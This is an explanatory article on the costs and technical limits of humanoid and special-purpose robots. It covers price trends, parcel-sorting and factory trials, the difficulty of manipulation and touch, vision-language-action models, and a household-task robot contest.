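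The buyer or the maker also has to teach the robot its job. Figure AI's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* claims that eight hours of carefully selected demonstrations are enough to train a package-handling skill. If that held for most jobs, setup would be very cheap. Setup took longer at a BMW car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure began testing there within six months of first starting up its Figure 02 robot and reached full deployment within ten months, which suggests about four months of preparation for a single task. Fortune (2025) found that until some time in March 2025 a Figure robot worked at the plant only during off-hours. Some of these difficulties came from being first, and later customers should have an easier time.

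EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* presents a similar view from the research firm IDTechEx, which believes companies can already show a return on humanoids in selected deployments. But the firm expects large-scale use to require better software and easier integration as well as cheaper hardware.

So humanoids probably avoid part of the $80, but far from all of it. Kelkar's ratio is also a round figure for robots in general, and it fits a factory arm much better than a small home machine like a robot vacuum, which needs no safety fence. Integration cost is a serious handicap for custom-built industrial stations, but many special-purpose robots have hardly any, so a humanoid gains little over them by avoiding it.

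### How fast are humanoid prices falling?

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Much of this 72% drop comes from a change in what Unitree sells. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the company sold five of its full-size H1 robots in 2023, at nearly 600,000 yuan each, and introduced the smaller G1 the next year. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that by 2025 it was shipping more than 5,500 humanoids a year.

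List prices are lower still. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) for the G1 and 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) for the R1 Air. Comparable robots from other countries cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000.

A fairer comparison comes from Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University. One of his first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and Hindustan Times puts an equivalent Chinese machine today at around $50,000. That is a fall of about 14% a year for twenty years, much slower than the 47% a year that Unitree's averages imply.

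Prices could fall further without new inventions. Yicai Global puts the 2025 gross margin of Unitree's core business at 60%. If its humanoids have the same margin as its other products, the average one costs about 67,000 yuan to make.

These prices may not apply to industrial work. The G1 is about four feet tall, so despite its low price it is a poor substitute for a machine that can load car parts. Edwards reports that the Federal Communications Commission recently moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds, so American buyers may not be able to get one anyway. The robots he has in mind for American factories still cost several hundred thousand dollars.

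The purchase price is also only part of g. In the invented example, suppose again that six of the robot's ten cents are capital cost. A 72% cut in the purchase price would lower g to about 5.7 cents and raise the break-even volume from 1.11 million to about 2.1 million tasks. Most of the robot's cost per task would then be the four cents for supervision, setup and upkeep.

The cost of supervision could fall a lot. Edwards, whose company favors having supervisors step in only when something unusual happens, says one person can look after 50 or more robots this way, while teleoperation takes nearly all of a person's attention for each robot. At a wage of $30 an hour, supervision would cost 60 cents or less per robot-hour, compared with about $30 for teleoperation. Whether humanoids can work with so little help depends on how often they fail over long runs.

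### Sorting parcels

Parcel handling is the easiest job for comparing the two kinds of machine, because companies have shown both doing it for hours at a time. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes a livestream that Figure began in May 2026, showing its Figure 03 robots sorting packages at its San Jose headquarters. The company planned to run them for eight hours but kept going. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that they had sorted more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours. By the end, they had handled nearly 250,000 in 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to a report quoted by Human Progress. That is about 1,250 packages an hour.

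During the run, a person also competed against the robots over a ten-hour shift and narrowly won, by 12,924 parcels to 12,732, according to ForkLog. The difference was 0.04 seconds per parcel. The winner ended up with a sore forearm, while the robots kept working. Adcock said no human would ever win again, and he may well be right, given how fast the robots have improved. In 2025, Figure's previous model took just over four seconds per package, according to Futurism, compared with 2.83 seconds in the contest.

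A purpose-built machine was still about twice as fast. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that Plus One Robotics' system made 19,784 picks in the company's own eight-hour livestream, or about 2,470 an hour. Edwards puts specialized machines at 1,300 to nearly 3,000 picks an hour, depending on the application, and the best humanoid demonstrations at only around 1,000, which is below the rate Figure had achieved three months before his article. At the bottom of his range, specialized machines are barely faster than Figure's robot.

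Both companies tested their own products and reported their own figures, and those figures are not directly comparable. Plus One counted picks, while Figure's robots also had to turn each package so that a scanner could read the label. A run without hardware failures can still include mistakes. Figure claimed in 2025 that its robot turned labels the right way 95% of the time. At that rate, about 12,500 of the 250,000 packages would have needed another attempt.

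More importantly for cost, Figure's robots took turns. The 1,250 packages an hour came from one workstation, but the buyer would have to pay for every robot in the rotation. If it takes three robots to keep one workstation running, the capital cost per package is three times what it would be with a single robot.

The table uses the two measured speeds and the invented values A = $100,000 and m = $0.01. The humanoids' hourly costs are also invented and cover every robot needed to keep one work position filled.

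| Humanoid cost per hour | Cost per parcel | Break-even parcels a year | Hours a year the sorter must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $0.10 | 1.11 million | 450 |
| $62.50 | $0.05 | 2.5 million | 1,010 |
| $25 | $0.02 | 10 million | 4,050 |
| $15 | $0.012 | 50 million | Over 20,000 |

A buyer can also keep employing people. Paid $25 an hour, the person who won the contest would cost just under two cents per parcel, so nobody would buy humanoids for this job at the costs in the top two rows. Humanoids become attractive when they cost around $25 an hour. The sorter then has to run for about two full shifts a day to be the better buy, which a busy parcel hub can manage but a small warehouse probably can't.

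At $15 an hour, the sorter would need more hours than there are in a year to break even, so the humanoid would always be cheaper. This result depends heavily on the sorter's running cost, m. If m were half a cent instead of one cent, the sorter would break even at about 14 million parcels, which it could handle in about 5,800 hours. Nobody can tell which machine is cheaper from their speeds without real cost figures for both.

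The answer could depend on how long the robot lasts. Hindustan Times reports that Reflex, the Brooklyn company with the wheeled humanoid, wants the wires in its robots to withstand at least 20 million bends. If each parcel bends a wire once, 20 million bends would take 16,000 hours at Figure's pace, or nearly two years of non-stop work. A $100,000 robot that lasted that long would cost half a cent per parcel in capital. If it wore out in a tenth of the time, it would cost five cents per parcel, more than twice the cost of the person.

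### A humanoid employed as a specialist

In the BMW trial, a humanoid worked in a factory that already had plenty of robots. According to Figure AI, it took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within five millimetres, and then six-axis industrial robots welded them. It had 84 seconds for each cycle of three parts, 37 of them for loading. Over eleven months it loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours and contributed to over 30,000 cars.

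These figures imply about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds on average. At the required 84 seconds, the work would have taken about 700 hours. It is unclear from Figure's account whether the robot spent the extra time waiting for the line or was often slow. Figure gives its targets for accuracy (above 99% per shift) and human interventions (none), but not the results. The forearm broke more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

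This was specialist work, since the robot did one repetitive task at one station, but the low volume made it a fairly good task for a humanoid. At the hypothetical $100,000 a year, a custom loading station would have been cheaper only if the humanoid cost more than $80 an hour over those 1,250 hours. A full year of ten-hour shifts would be about 2,500 hours, which lowers that threshold to $40. This comparison assumes that the humanoid replaces an expensive custom machine, but BMW could also have kept the worker, or perhaps used another standard arm with a camera and a gripper.

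BMW has since given Figure a different job at the same plant. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says that Figure 03 will take unsorted components from large containers and put them into a trolley for the assembly line. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* claims that this is "structurally infeasible" for traditional fixed automation or a six-axis arm, because the robot has to handle delicate parts and pull a heavy cart. That may be true of an arm bolted to the floor, but it doesn't rule out two arms on a wheeled base, which could be cheaper than a robot with legs.

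BMW is more modest about the project. Torka calls humanoid robotics a "complement to existing automation", and once the trolley is full, an automated tugger train or a transport robot will take the parts to the assembly workers. The second job shows that one company's humanoids can do different work in the same factory. But Figure retired the old model and sent a new one to do it, so BMW didn't get the main saving that a general-purpose robot offers. To get that saving, the same robots would have to load sheet metal for part of the day and sort components for the rest, spreading the cost of one machine over two jobs too small to justify their own stations.

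## Why is handling objects harder to automate than driving or flying?

A humanoid can split its day between two jobs only if its hands can handle both, and hands are the weakest part of today's robots. Cars drive themselves through cities and drones fly themselves along power lines, but no robot can reliably pick up whatever is on a kitchen table. Most people would probably guess the opposite, since a child can clear a table but flying a plane takes lessons.

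The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in a 1988 book. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility (quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). Roboticists now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that the parts of the brain that control sensing and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at the older skills that they don't notice the difficulty.

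Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that the human retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and that a robot's computer would need a few hundred instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take more than a billion instructions a second, and he extrapolated to about 100 trillion for the whole brain. Until about 1990, the computers in research robots ran roughly one million instructions a second. In 1980 a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to find its way through 30 metres of obstacles.

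Computing power can't be the whole explanation. A single high-end AI chip now performs more than 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, yet robots still struggle to handle cups. AI as Normal Technology also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. It argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it looks true mainly because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

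That criticism seems fair. Moravec's own examples were perception and mobility, and robotaxis now do both well enough to carry paying passengers. Handling objects has lagged behind, so it needs a separate explanation.

### What changes when a machine has to touch things

A car or a drone mostly has to avoid touching things. The exceptions are the car's contact with the road and the drone's with the air, which engineers can measure in advance and which stay fairly similar from one trip to the next. Small errors also do little harm, such as when a car passes a cyclist at a distance of 1.4 metres instead of 1.5.

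A hand has to make contact, and then an error of a few millimetres becomes a force. To a first approximation,

F = kx

where k is the stiffness of the arm and x is how far past the surface it is trying to go. Suppose a robot misjudges the position of a wine glass by 5 mm. An arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre would press on the glass with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes. An arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre would press with only one newton.

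Roboticists have known how to make a robot arm behave softly for more than 40 years. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes an arm writing on a whiteboard. Engineers program it as if it had a spring and shock absorber attached, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface, so that the marker writes accurately without getting crushed. But this method requires a lot of knowledge about the robot, its surroundings and the task, according to Scott Kuindersma, who worked for many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A factory engineer has that knowledge because the task is the same every day, while a household robot would need it for every object in the house.

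Tools can provide some of the softness that a rigid robot lacks. When OpenAI's Astra paints with a robotic arm, the brush's bristles bend, so an error of a few millimetres changes the width of a stroke but doesn't break anything. This may be part of why a language model can paint this way.

Friction is harder to deal with because a camera can't measure it directly. Two fingers can hold up an object of weight W only if

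2μN ≥ W

where N is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. A plastic cup of water weighing 3 newtons needs 3 newtons from each finger if it is dry and μ is 0.5. If it is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 7.5 newtons. Now suppose the cup buckles at 5 newtons. The robot can pick up the dry cup easily, but it can't hold the wet one this way at all and has to support it from below. The two cups may look the same. A person would feel the wet one start to slip, because nerve endings in the fingertips pick up the tiny vibrations that slipping causes.

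Many objects also change shape when touched. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all behave differently when picked up (Understanding AI, 2026). A pillow changes shape as soon as the robot's fingers close on it, so the robot's first camera image is no longer accurate.

A robot's own weight also makes handling objects harder. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that robot bodies are stiff and have high inertia, so small errors damage delicate objects. The usual remedy is to move slowly. He compares this to moving a chair with a car, which is possible if you creep forward. This is partly why Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, grasps car parts very slowly but moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor.

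Handling is easier to automate than driving in one respect, because most mistakes are easy to correct. A robot can pick up a sock it has dropped, but a car can't undo hitting a pedestrian. This is partly why Waymo needed more than 15 years to get from its first tests on public roads to its present service. But every retry takes time, which raises the cost per task, and retrying doesn't help if the robot breaks an egg.

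### Why simulation works better for running than for handling

In August 2026 a two-legged robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds (CNA, *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*). It won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026). The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds.

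Simulation has contributed a lot to this kind of progress. Engineers used to write equations for each part of a robot's gait. Now they let a neural network practise in many simulated runs, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards good results. The network learns a "policy", a rule for turning sensor readings into movements. The robots also needed better motors. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered springier ones, told Quanta Magazine that robots with conventional motors broke whenever a learned movement went wrong.

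Simulation works well for running because engineers already know almost everything that matters, including the weight of each limb, the strength of each motor, and that the track is flat and hard. "The floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics firm Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI.

The record run also showed gaps in this kind of practice. After finishing, Tiangong Ultra hit a padded barrier and fell over, with sparks flying from its waist. The padding suggests that the organisers expected collisions, so the crash itself was not much of a failure. But Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, told CNA that it raised harder questions about whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake.

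Jim Fan's phrase "blind gymnast" refers to these weaknesses. Tiangong Ultra used a map to find its position on the track, but a map of an empty track would not show a child who walked onto it. The robot is also fairly specialised, although its run was the most famous humanoid feat of the year. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* reports that the robot's makers designed this model specifically for track and field, with a lighter structure and upgraded joints.

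Engineers can reduce the blind-gymnast problem by adding random trip hazards to the simulation. Handling needs much more, because the simulation has to include the objects as well as the robot. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes the simulation gap to countless small details, such as friction, squishy materials and odd lighting. To prepare a robot for the plastic cup, a simulator would have to model the wet surface and the buckling wall accurately, because a policy trained with the wrong friction will squeeze with the wrong force. The next object would have to be modelled just as accurately.

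A newer approach is to train robots inside a world model, an AI system that generates a kind of interactive video of a scene. Hindustan Times reports that Waymo and the British driving-software firm Wayve already use world models to prepare cars for very unusual situations, and that robot makers are adopting them too, although these models perform poorly on anything outside their training data. World models should help more with driving than with handling objects, because a driving simulator mainly has to reproduce how a street looks and how things on it move, while the forces at a fingertip hardly show up in video.

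Simulation is still useful for handling objects. Agrawal is trying to use it to teach humanoids springy, yielding behaviour, whereas most methods teach them to move between fixed positions. Legged robots also still have trouble moving around in everyday settings. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Digit could manage any set of stairs or any doorway, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma was no more confident about Atlas. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) similarly described robots that can do backflips but struggle to climb stairs or grab a glass of water.

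### Brooks's argument about touch

Simulation may be a poor way to teach robots to use their hands, and Brooks argues in his 2025 essay that having them learn by watching people won't work either. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his argument is still worth considering on its merits.

He starts with Figure's and Tesla's plans to teach humanoids to handle objects from video. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can use their hands as people do. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. The companies were hopeful because neural networks had already learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from very large amounts of data, and had beaten programs that engineers had spent decades designing by hand.

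Brooks replies that those networks did not learn from raw data. Engineers had already chosen and prepared the right signals:

- Speech systems typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands. Much of this processing came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.
- Image systems arrange the pixels in a grid and look for the same small patterns everywhere in it. The design goes back to research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
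- Language models break text into about 50,000 kinds of fragments and turn each one into a long list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3. Writing itself was already a way of storing language so that someone else could use it later.

People can record sounds and images, send them and play them back, but nobody has developed a standard way to do this for touch, such as the feel of a match between two fingers. Engineers therefore don't know which touch signals to give a neural network.

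Brooks argues that dexterity depends on those missing signals. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and the muscles also sense force. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she kept failing to pick up a match, then fumbled with it, and took about four times as long. Video of her hands would show the movements but not the sensations that guided them. Brooks concludes that robots trained on such video are learning from the wrong data.

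He adds that it may also be learning the wrong thing. A typical policy maps sensor readings at one moment to the robot's next action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The historical half of the argument is weaker. Three successes with carefully prepared inputs don't prove that preparation is always necessary, and later image models have succeeded with much less built-in structure. Brooks also admits that language models became fluent without the physical experience almost everyone expected them to need. A sceptic could have used similar reasoning to predict that they would fail.

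But a language model's training data contains examples of exactly what it has to produce, which is text, whereas a robot has to produce forces, which video doesn't record. Even the movements are hard to recover, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in Scientific American, because video is flat and doesn't show the hand's detailed motions. This part of Brooks's case would hold even if he were wrong about speech and images.

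The match experiment is less decisive than it looks. The woman did eventually light the match, and she had spent all her life learning to do it with feeling in her fingers. A robot that never had touch might find other ways. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and not enough for factory work or nursing, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. That is a good answer, but it narrows the claim and doesn't settle how much useful work a robot could do with less than human dexterity.

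### How far robots get without much touch

Brooks's essay cited a list of household challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague at the time, as examples of what robots couldn't do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose robot models, reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it had trained its robots to do most of them. With grippers instead of hands, the robots washed a greasy pan, turned a key in a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a sock inside out. They succeeded only about half the time on average, but the company needed less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks.

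Holson had guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. A key requires much greater accuracy, so a robot's success with one was a real advance. It is also evidence that robots can do some delicate tasks without a rich sense of touch. Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox mainly to robots' lack of data, since nobody writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan.

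However, the result doesn't show that video is enough. Physical Intelligence trained its robots mainly by teleoperation, so the data included what the robots' own joints and grippers did, which a recording of human hands leaves out. The robots were also slow, taking four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, according to Understanding AI. The woman with numb fingertips took about four times as long as usual, so perhaps she and the robots both worked slowly to make up for missing touch.

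Some tasks can't be done in slow motion. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks that included two of these, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no one who had announced a solution to anything on the list.

Researchers disagree about what robots lack. Russ Tedrake of MIT says that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses", because today's robots are incredibly capable when a person controls them remotely. His argument is strong, especially because the operator usually feels little of what the robot touches. But the operator also has a lifetime of experience handling things like slippery cups, and it is unclear how a robot could learn this from data that doesn't include forces. Carolina Parada, the head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says her team was surprised by how far its models could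 go with no other sensing. She still thinks they would very likely need something more, even with an internet-sized supply of position data. Kuindersma says that some useful tasks don't require force control, but that no useful autonomous humanoid will work by controlling positions alone.

Engineers have also begun to collect the data that Brooks says is missing. Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. When the wearer moves a finger, the robot finger moves too, and its sensors record the contact while the wearer feels some of the force. Brooks praises this work. He objects to learning from ordinary video, so a robot that became dexterous using such gloves wouldn't prove him wrong.

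His argument applies to fewer tasks than the title of his essay suggests. Robots can learn many handling tasks without much touch sensing if the work is slow, visible and tolerant of mistakes. They probably need touch sensing for fast work, fragile objects and anything out of the cameras' view, such as finding one shirt in a full gym bag.

### Strong arms, insensitive hands and heavy batteries

Strength and speed are no longer the main problem. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm from the Korean university KAIST that weighs 8.9 kg, can hold 20 kg for a minute and can move its end at up to 20.6 metres a second. The arm met or beat 13 of 14 targets for force and speed, which were drawn from measurements of men somewhat stronger and faster than average, and missed the last by less than half a newton. But it ends at the wrist, because designing a hand was outside the project.

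Hindustan Times claims that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, while Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and working life for real industrial use. Both could be right, since a hand can be dexterous in a demonstration and still break within weeks on a production line. The forearm was already the weak point of Figure's robot at BMW.

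Robot hands lag even further behind in sensitivity. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told Hindustan Times that they can't match human hands in this. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch or notice a small difference in temperature. Even with good enough sensors, programmers would have to work out how the robot should respond to the signals.

A better hand also makes the arm harder to control. An object's resistance to turning, or inertia, grows with the square of its distance from the joint, so a kilogram of motors in the hand, 70 cm from the shoulder, adds 49 times as much inertia as a kilogram 10 cm away. This adds to the inertia that Agrawal complains about. To reduce inertia at the shoulder, Kim and colleagues moved some of the motor weight in their arm closer to the body, which cut it by 15%.

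Batteries involve a similar trade-off. A larger battery lets a robot work for longer but makes it heavier, so it uses more energy to move. Legs add to the problem. People store energy in their tendons at each step and reuse it, but Brooks says that most current humanoids balance by pumping in a lot of energy through powerful motors, which also makes them dangerous to stand near when they fall. Factory arms don't need batteries because they plug into the wall. For humanoids, one solution is to change batteries more often, and UBTECH's Walker S2 can swap its own.

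### Why rolling, flying and suction have the advantage

A narrow machine can avoid most of these difficulties because its designers choose what it touches. An inspection drone only has to look. A robot vacuum moves dirt with air and brushes, without grasping anything. A robotaxi's passengers open the doors and lift their own luggage. In 2000, Moravec expected self-driving forklifts and floor cleaners to come first, then robot vacuums, and only after that arms for dusting and picking things up.

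A narrow machine that has to pick things up can often use suction. A cup 5 cm across has an area of about 20 square centimetres. If the pressure inside is half an atmosphere lower than outside, the outside air presses the object against the cup with a force of about 100 newtons, enough in principle to hold a 10 kg parcel. The cup needs only one reasonably smooth surface. It doesn't have to reach around the parcel or balance the force of several fingers, and landing a centimetre off target usually doesn't matter.

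Brooks points out that soft shipping packages and suction cups have developed together, so that many parcels are now easier to grab by suction than in any other way. Part of a world built for humans is already adapting to simple robots. Simple grippers have lasted for a similar reason. Engineers developed the two-fingered parallel gripper in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties, so a factory that knows which part it will be lifting can order a suitable one, and the fingers need very little sense of touch.

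This advantage would shrink if engineers solved manipulation, though more for some machines than others. Theophile Gervet, the president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the core unsolved problem and that solving it would unlock more than 90% of the value in robotics. His company would profit from a solution, so the figure may be too high. The advantage would shrink most for custom picking and loading stations, which exist largely because general-purpose robot hands aren't good enough. If a robot could handle an unfamiliar part as well as a familiar one, those stations would be worth using only where they cost less per task.

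Robotaxis, drones and robot vacuums would lose much less, because a good hand doesn't help a machine fly or carry passengers across a city. Humanoids wouldn't get all the gains either, because two skilled hands work just as well mounted above a conveyor belt.

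## Can one learned model control many tasks and many bodies?

Skilled robot hands mounted above a conveyor belt would need much the same software as skilled hands on a humanoid, so several companies are trying to train one model that can run many kinds of robot. They have partly succeeded. The same model can now learn very different chores and control robots from more than one company, but it usually needs new recordings for each task, and sometimes for each new product it must pick up.

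### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model in stages, starting with a model that has already learned from text and images, and perhaps video. This model has never controlled a robot, but it can recognise a teapot and connect it with water, so nobody has to teach it that. The roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, finds it "wild" that this works.

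The engineers then train the model on recordings of robots at work, most of them from teleoperation. In the usual setup, which Holson describes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the operator either moves a second copy of the robot, which the first one imitates, or wears a virtual-reality headset and holds controllers. Each recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's commands, and the model learns to predict the commands from the images and joint positions. Physical Intelligence's first model learned from about 10,000 hours of these recordings, according to *pi models*, a summary on a personal website.

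The last stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the job the robot will do. An operator typically performs a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Some companies then let the robot practise by itself. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced a version of its model that used reinforcement learning to raise its success rate and speed.

Predicting movements is harder than it sounds because there is often more than one good answer. Suppose half the operators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right. A model that minimises its average error will aim for the middle and knock the cup over. Physical Intelligence's models avoid this with a method called flow matching. Let x₁ be a recorded sequence of movements and x₀ a list of random numbers of the same length. Engineers mix the two,

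x = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

with t between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the direction from the random numbers to the recording, which is x₁ − x₀. When the robot is working, the model starts from new random numbers and follows the predicted directions in small steps until it arrives at a movement. Some starting points lead to the left of the cup and others to the right, but few lead to the middle. Ali, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid World Models*, use almost the same formula to generate video of what a humanoid's camera would show next.

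The model produces movements in short sequences called chunks. The robot carries out one chunk, sends back new images and joint positions, and gets the next. *pi models* reports a time of 63 milliseconds per chunk for π0.6, the Physical Intelligence model behind most of the results below. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels about three centimetres in that time. This hardly matters for a towel on a table but matters a lot for anything that is moving.

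Not everyone thinks the text and images are necessary. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* contrasts Physical Intelligence with a competitor, Generalist, which builds its robot models from scratch.

### What carries over from one body to another

To train one model on several robots, engineers need a common format for the robots' movements. A simple solution is to give the model a fixed number of outputs and leave the spare ones unused. An arm with six joints and a gripper would use seven outputs, two such arms would use 14, and a humanoid with fingers would need many more.

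A shared format doesn't make skills interchangeable. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, considers transferring a specialist laundry robot's skill to a humanoid. What a shirt looks like, what counts as a good fold and how to tell that a sleeve is trapped can carry over. The movements often can't, because a fixed arm can reach across a table without falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance. Research projects such as Open X-Embodiment pool recordings from many different robots to find out how much transfers.

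In a published comparison, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.6 and a standard vision-language model for a set of household tasks. π0.6 had already learned from many other robot recordings, while the vision-language model had learned from none.

| Starting point | Average success | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.6, with earlier robot training | 52% | 72% |
| Standard model, without it | 0% | 9% |

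Experience with other tasks clearly helps a robot learn a new one. The comparison is much weaker evidence that experience with other bodies helps, because the standard model had no robot recordings at all. A proper test would train one model on, say, 10,000 hours from a single type of robot and another on 10,000 hours from ten types, then try both on the same robot. I wouldn't be surprised if the mixed model lost, since only a tenth of its hours might come from the robot in the test. It should win when the robot is new and has few recordings of its own, which is the case that matters most to a company designing an unusual machine.

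Some commercial evidence suggests that the same model can be useful in different machines. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes tests of π0.6 with two robotics firms. One, Weave Robotics, used it in a laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners that worked without help 92% of the time. In a warehouse, the model packed 165 items an hour. A partner company quoted by Physical Intelligence says that each new version of the model has shortened cycle times and raised success rates at its customers' sites.

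These results are useful, but the companies have an incentive to present them favorably. At 92%, a robot needs help for almost five minutes in every hour. One person could therefore look after at most 12 robots, even if no two ever needed help at once, which is far fewer than the 50 or more that Edwards considers possible. The laundry and warehouse robots probably also needed their own fine-tuning, so they shared only the model they started from.

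Figure instead trains its model for one body. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reproduces the company's account of Helix 02, which combines a network for balance and whole-body control, another that connects every sensor to every joint, and a third that reasons about the task. In Figure's demonstration, the robot walked and handled objects for four minutes, completing 61 actions in a row and sometimes using its hips and feet as well as its hands. An arm bolted to a table can't provide training data for closing something with a hip. It is too early to tell whether a model gains more from making full use of one body or from having the larger set of recordings that many bodies provide.

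### Fifteen household tasks

The best public test of generality so far is a contest that Holson announced on his blog in September 2025. He chose 15 tasks that he thought would require new techniques, and demonstrated them himself. The robot had to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as he did. Although he called the contest the Humanoid Olympic Games, he allowed robots on wheels, but he ruled out industrial orange peelers, which do only one task.

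The table shows who had done each task when Holson published a second list in January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
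| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: nobody without a tool |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

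Physical Intelligence did ten of the tasks within about three and a half months. Some reports say eleven because its robot also peeled an orange, but it broke the rules by using a metal tool. In Holson's key task, someone was supposed to drop a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot had to use the right key without putting the keys down. The company's robot picked its key up from a table instead.

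Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He had also expected spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, and keys and socks to require hands with many fingers. He wrote that he was wrong, because the company had used "pure vision and pincer grippers". Most of the tasks on his list did not need a humanlike hand, although he had designed the list to require one. The cameras on the robot's wrists are close enough to show the rubber fingers bending and the bread giving way, so the model can estimate force from the images.

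The plain body set some limits. The gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of the dress shirt, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm Xingdong Era claimed in April 2026 to have peeled one with a robot's bare hands. BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence with its tool. Xingdong Era also claims to have turned a sock inside out after 120 demonstrations instead of 176. These are the company's own figures, but if they are right, better hands extend the range of tasks.

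The contest awards a medal for a single good video, so a robot that fails half the time can win one. At Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52%, a robot with one try at each of five such tasks would finish all five only about 4% of the time. For a 20-step chore to succeed nine times out of ten, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

### The harder set

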